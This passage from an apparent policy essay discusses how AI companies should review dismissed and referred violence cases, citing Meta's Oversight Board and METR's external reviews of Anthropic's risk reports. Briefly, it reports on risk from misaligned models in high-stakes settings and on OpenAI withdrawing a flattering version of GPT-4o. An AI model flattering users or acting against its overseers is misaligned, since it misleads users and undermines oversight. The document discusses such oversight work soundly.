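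In one of the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision more highly if the man survived than if he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. When asked, students generally agreed that the outcome should not affect their ratings. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost 700 people in 2023 and found the same effect.

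Hindsight bias makes a reviewer think an attack was easy to foresee. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the attack had only a 0.2% chance of happening and still think less of the investigator who let the user go, so better risk estimates would not remove this bias.

### Judging the record before learning the outcome

People can't reliably ignore an outcome they know, so the company should keep it from reviewers until they have judged the decision. A reviewer first reads the decision record and the messages staff had at the time. They then write down how likely an attack seemed, whether the decider applied the company's rule correctly, whether staff missed any fact they could have found, and whether the decider answered the dissent. The company reveals what happened only after the reviewer has submitted these answers and can no longer change them.

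The outcome is still worth knowing, because it is evidence about the estimates and the rule. In case 0417, the invented decision record, one investigator put the chance of an attack at about 0.2% and the other at about 2%. An attack would be ten times as likely if the second investigator was right. A year without an attack would be only about 2% more likely if the first was right, so it would be almost no evidence either way. The company therefore needs a great many cases without an attack to learn anything from them, but a single attack is a good reason to look for similar files at once.

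If the company reviews only cases that ended badly, reviewers will guess the outcome as soon as they receive a file. To hide it, the company should mix each such file with several similar ones in which nothing happened, and change the names and dates. No disguise would work for the Tumbler Ridge account, because almost anyone qualified to review it has read about the shooting. Only a review before February 2026 could have produced a judgement uninfluenced by the outcome, which is one of the best reasons to re-examine disputed dismissals within weeks.

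Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, the outside evaluator, considered whether the report's evidence supported this claim separately from whether the claim was correct. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed, but later evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. METR published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original, which judged the report as METR had first received it.

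The same principle should apply to successes. If an investigator refers a user because of a rude joke and the police happen to find a bomb, the referral saved lives, but the company shouldn't teach other investigators to refer people for rude jokes.

### Finding the users whom staff wrongly dismissed

Someone has to look for cases that the company wrongly dismissed, because it will otherwise see no sign of the mistake until the user carries out an attack. Wrong referrals are easier to discover because the user may complain or sue.

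In the hypothetical pool of 5,000 flagged accounts, the reviewer referred about 500 users and dismissed the other 4,496, one of whom will carry out an attack. If a second person reads 300 of the dismissed files at random, there is about a 7% chance that the attacker's file is among them. If that person recognises only 80% of dangerous users, as the first reviewer does, the chance of catching the attacker falls to about 5%. The company would have to read half of the dismissed files to have an even chance of including the attacker's.

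Such a check can find no mistakes even when there are many. If the reviewer had dismissed 43 attackers instead of one, a random sample of 300 files would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had checked 300 dismissals and found no mistakes, even though it couldn't rule out dozens.

Reviewers are much more likely to find a mistake if they choose files where one is likely than if they choose files at random. These include cases near the threshold, where a small error in the estimate would have changed the decision, and cases with recorded dissent. With the error rates used earlier, a second reviewer who independently read all 4,496 dismissed files would disagree with the dismissal of about 450 harmless users, and would have an 80% chance of also disagreeing with the dismissal of the attacker. A random sample of 450 files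 would have only a 10% chance of including the attacker.

Staff may judge repeat flags separately and never consider them together. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a user with a 0.2% chance of attacking, and the software later flags the same user again. If dangerous users are three times as likely as harmless ones to be flagged a second time, the chance rises to about 0.6%. That is above the 0.33% threshold for an attack 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even if the new messages look no worse than the old ones. OpenAI has recently gained another source of such signals. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. A person should read the user's whole history when an account reaches that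 stage.

The next table assumes that 300 of the dismissed files are near the threshold, disputed or repeatedly flagged, and that there is a 50% chance the missed attacker is among them.

| How the company uses 300 readings | Chance of including the missed attacker |
|---|---|
| 300 files at random | 7% |
| All 300 of the higher-risk files | 50% |
| 250 of the higher-risk files and 50 at random from the rest | 42% |

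The 50% chance is a guess, but the higher-risk files are the better choice as long as they contain more than 7% of the missed attackers, which seems very likely.

The mixture in the last row is probably best, even though it gives up eight percentage points. The higher-risk files are those that staff or software already had doubts about, so they won't include an attacker whom everyone dismissed because of a shared bias. A random check by someone with different training might find that attacker's file.

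A company can also plant test files to measure how often reviewers miss dangerous users. Airport security similarly uses software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers dismiss 6 of 30 planted files, the estimated miss rate is 20%, although with so few files the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%. The method tests only for the kinds of attacker the company can imitate, and someone has to make sure that no planted file reaches the police.

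### A review procedure

Reviewing a dismissal can still prevent an attack. If an attack is equally likely on any day in the eight months after a dismissal, seven-eighths of the risk remains after 30 days and about five-eighths after 90 days. The deadlines below are suggestions. Nobody should review their own decision.

| What triggers the review | Who reviews it | Deadline | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
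| One person made an urgent referral alone | An investigator who took no part | The next morning | Correct or add to what the police have |
| A decider rejected a recommendation to refer | An investigator from another team and an outside reviewer | 7 days | Reopen the case |
| Staff dismissed a case near the threshold | An investigator new to the case | 30 days | Reopen the case |
| Software flags a dismissed user again | An investigator, who reads all the flags together | 24 hours, or at once if the threat is urgent | Treat it as a new case |
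| A quarter ends | An outside reviewer, who reads random dismissals and referrals | 30 days | Reopen cases and report the error rate to the board |
| The company lowers its threshold | Investigators, who reread cases just below the old threshold | Before the new rule takes effect | Refer users under the new rule |
| A known user attacks someone, or a referral proves to be a false alarm | A panel with a majority of outsiders | Starts in 7 days and reports in 90 | Reopen similar cases and propose new rules |

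A reopened case goes to the head of investigations, or to the deputy if the head made the original decision. Letting the reviewers call the police themselves in ordinary cases would give a second group the referral power. The panel sends any proposal about the threshold to the binding committee that sets it, and the committee should have to answer in writing within 30 days.

To find cases the company missed, someone should search its records whenever the police or the press name a suspect in a serious attack. The search should cover only named suspects and files the company still holds, because routinely comparing every user with police databases would invade the privacy of millions of people.

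Decisions to hold back a model need reviewing too. Before a delay, the head of safety can write down what flaw testers might find in the extra time, and someone can check afterwards whether they found it. If testers find nothing during five delays in a row, the delays may be too long or the tests too weak. Companies are more likely to review a launch that went wrong, as OpenAI did publicly within days of withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

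Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff assess the severity of an AI safety incident and investigate its root cause, but OpenAI says only that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". If staff dismissed concerns about a user who had not yet attacked anyone, the case would probably never count as an incident.

Lawyers may worry that changing a rule after an attack looks like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using such a change to prove negligence. Rule 407 often doesn't protect the review that led to the change, so reviewers should write as carefully as the people who made the original record.

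### What research on after-action reviews supports

In an after-action review, people who have just finished a task discuss what they meant to happen, what happened and what to do differently. The US Army developed the method for training in the 1970s, and hospitals and airlines use similar debriefs.

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, so the average person or team with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found a slightly larger improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, or better than about 79% of those without a debrief.

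These effects are large for so little effort. But most of the studies involved tasks that people could soon repeat, such as simulated flights or medical emergencies, and the participants quickly learned how well they had done. A reviewer of flagged conversations has neither advantage. At the miss rate in the invented pool, a reviewer who dismisses 20 files a day would miss about one attacker in a working year, and might not hear of the attack for months.

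The research therefore gives good support for debriefing staff on the parts of the job they repeat often, such as handing a case to the night shift or giving the police a clear account. Practice emergencies come even closer to what the studies tested. A company could invent an urgent threat once a quarter, time how long the on-call staff take to decide, and hold the debrief that afternoon. There is much less reason to expect that discussing one missed attacker will help staff recognise the next, who may write completely differently.

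Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also counted a discussion as a debrief only if its purpose was learning, not judging or punishing people. An investigator who expects to lose their job for dismissing a concern has good reason to defend that decision instead of explaining their doubts. If someone may have broken a rule deliberately, a different group should investigate that separately.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the Trump suspension

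People inside a company can reopen a case the same day, but they may not want to embarrass their colleagues. The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and what they can order the company to do.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside body with power over a technology company's decisions. Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust, but does not employ its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a particular post or account unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

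On January 6, 2021, as supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol, Facebook removed two of his posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. It extended the suspension indefinitely the next day, and two weeks later asked the Oversight Board to review it. On May 5 the Board upheld the suspension because the posts had praised people engaged in violence. But it found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. The Board refused to choose a penalty itself, gave Facebook six months to decide on one, and accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities.

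Facebook replied within a month. It set the suspension at two years from January 7, 2021, published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest, and promised to carry out 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations in full. The company, by then called Meta, let Trump return in early 2023. In July 2024 it removed the special penalties for any further violations, and in January 2025 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

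The Board made Facebook replace an arbitrary penalty with a defined one and publish a rule for future cases, which an internal review might not have achieved. It had less success getting information from Facebook, which refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how Facebook's design had affected the spread of Trump's posts.

In early 2026, the Board took up its first case about a permanently disabled account. Meta has kept control of its larger policies. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, changes that the Board later criticised as hasty.

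An AI company could usefully give a similar body binding power over bans. The Board took more than three months to rule on the suspension, which is much too long when someone has threatened violence. For referrals, an outside body should therefore review past cases and tell the company which rules to change.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report with far more access than Facebook gave the Oversight Board, but the public still saw little of the evidence. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and reported signs that AI was speeding up research.

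In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was therefore defensible but understated the acceleration.

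The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

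Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a companion report, says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe.

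Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Brinsa describes as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and nobody outside the company can tell how many were necessary.

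The evaluators were not completely independent of the company. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also admitted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, as Bot Mutiny notes.

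These terms were still better than those of a smaller review two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A company that intends to publish a review anyway loses little by giving up its veto, and readers can then be sure that they would have seen an unfavourable review.

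To address the redactions, a second independent body could read the full version and report whether each deletion was justified. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. Congress could also demand the material. Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI).

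METR's judgement about the threshold refers to a date in July, and METR published its findings almost four months later. By then, Anthropic's staff could have been using newer models for weeks. When a company is deciding whether to release a model or use it internally, a short outside review beforehand would be more useful than a thorough one afterwards, and the company could commission both.

### What companies have to disclose

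California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 10 days for a first report when a model may have led to someone's death. OpenAI says it will check whether each incident is reportable and meet the legal deadlines.

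These reports go to officials, who may not publish them. California's rule covers events such as a dangerous loss of control over a model, so a company that dismissed messages from a user who later killed someone would usually have nothing to report under it.

OpenAI has promised to publish more about violence, starting with a Community Safety Report due in early 2027. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, and new editions should follow every six months. The company says it will explain how it detects and investigates threats, give anonymised examples, and include "relevant data". As Rijo points out, it has not committed to specific figures, and it will decide which findings are "meaningful". OpenAI could therefore keep its promise with a report that gives examples but no error rates.

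The figures below would let outsiders judge much more. A company should publish them for periods of equal length and include the previous period's figures for comparison.

| Figure | What to count | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | Accounts that a person read, beside the number software flagged | Whether staff can keep up |
| Referrals | Reports to the police, by region, type of threat and urgency | How the company applies its threshold |
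| Time taken | The median time from flag to decision, and the time for the slowest tenth of cases | Whether threats wait over nights and weekends |
| Overruled recommendations | Cases in which a decider rejected a recommendation, whether to refer or to dismiss | How often managers and specialists disagree |
| Reopened cases | Dismissals that a later review reversed | Whether reviews change anything |
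| Confirmed false alarms | Referrals after which evidence showed that the user posed no threat | Harm to innocent users |
| Confirmed misses | Serious attacks by users whom staff had flagged and not referred | Failures to protect victims |

The time taken on the slowest cases matters because an average can hide long delays, such as the one from Friday to Tuesday over the threat naming Anthropic's chief executive. The number of overruled recommendations would show whether the reported disagreement over the Tumbler Ridge account was unusual.

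The counts of confirmed false alarms and misses will both be too low, because the police often won't tell a company what they found, and a decision not to charge someone doesn't prove that they were harmless. The company should ask for the result of each referral after 30 and 90 days and publish how many remain unresolved, rather than count those as successes. It should also publish false alarms and misses together, because a company criticized only for misses could reduce them by reporting almost everyone, and one criticized only for false alarms could reduce those by reporting almost no one.

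Some totals, such as a single referral in a small country, will be small enough to identify a user, and the company can combine them with those of neighbouring regions. An outside evaluator could work on the company's premises to check the published counts against a sample of files, so that no user's messages leave the building.
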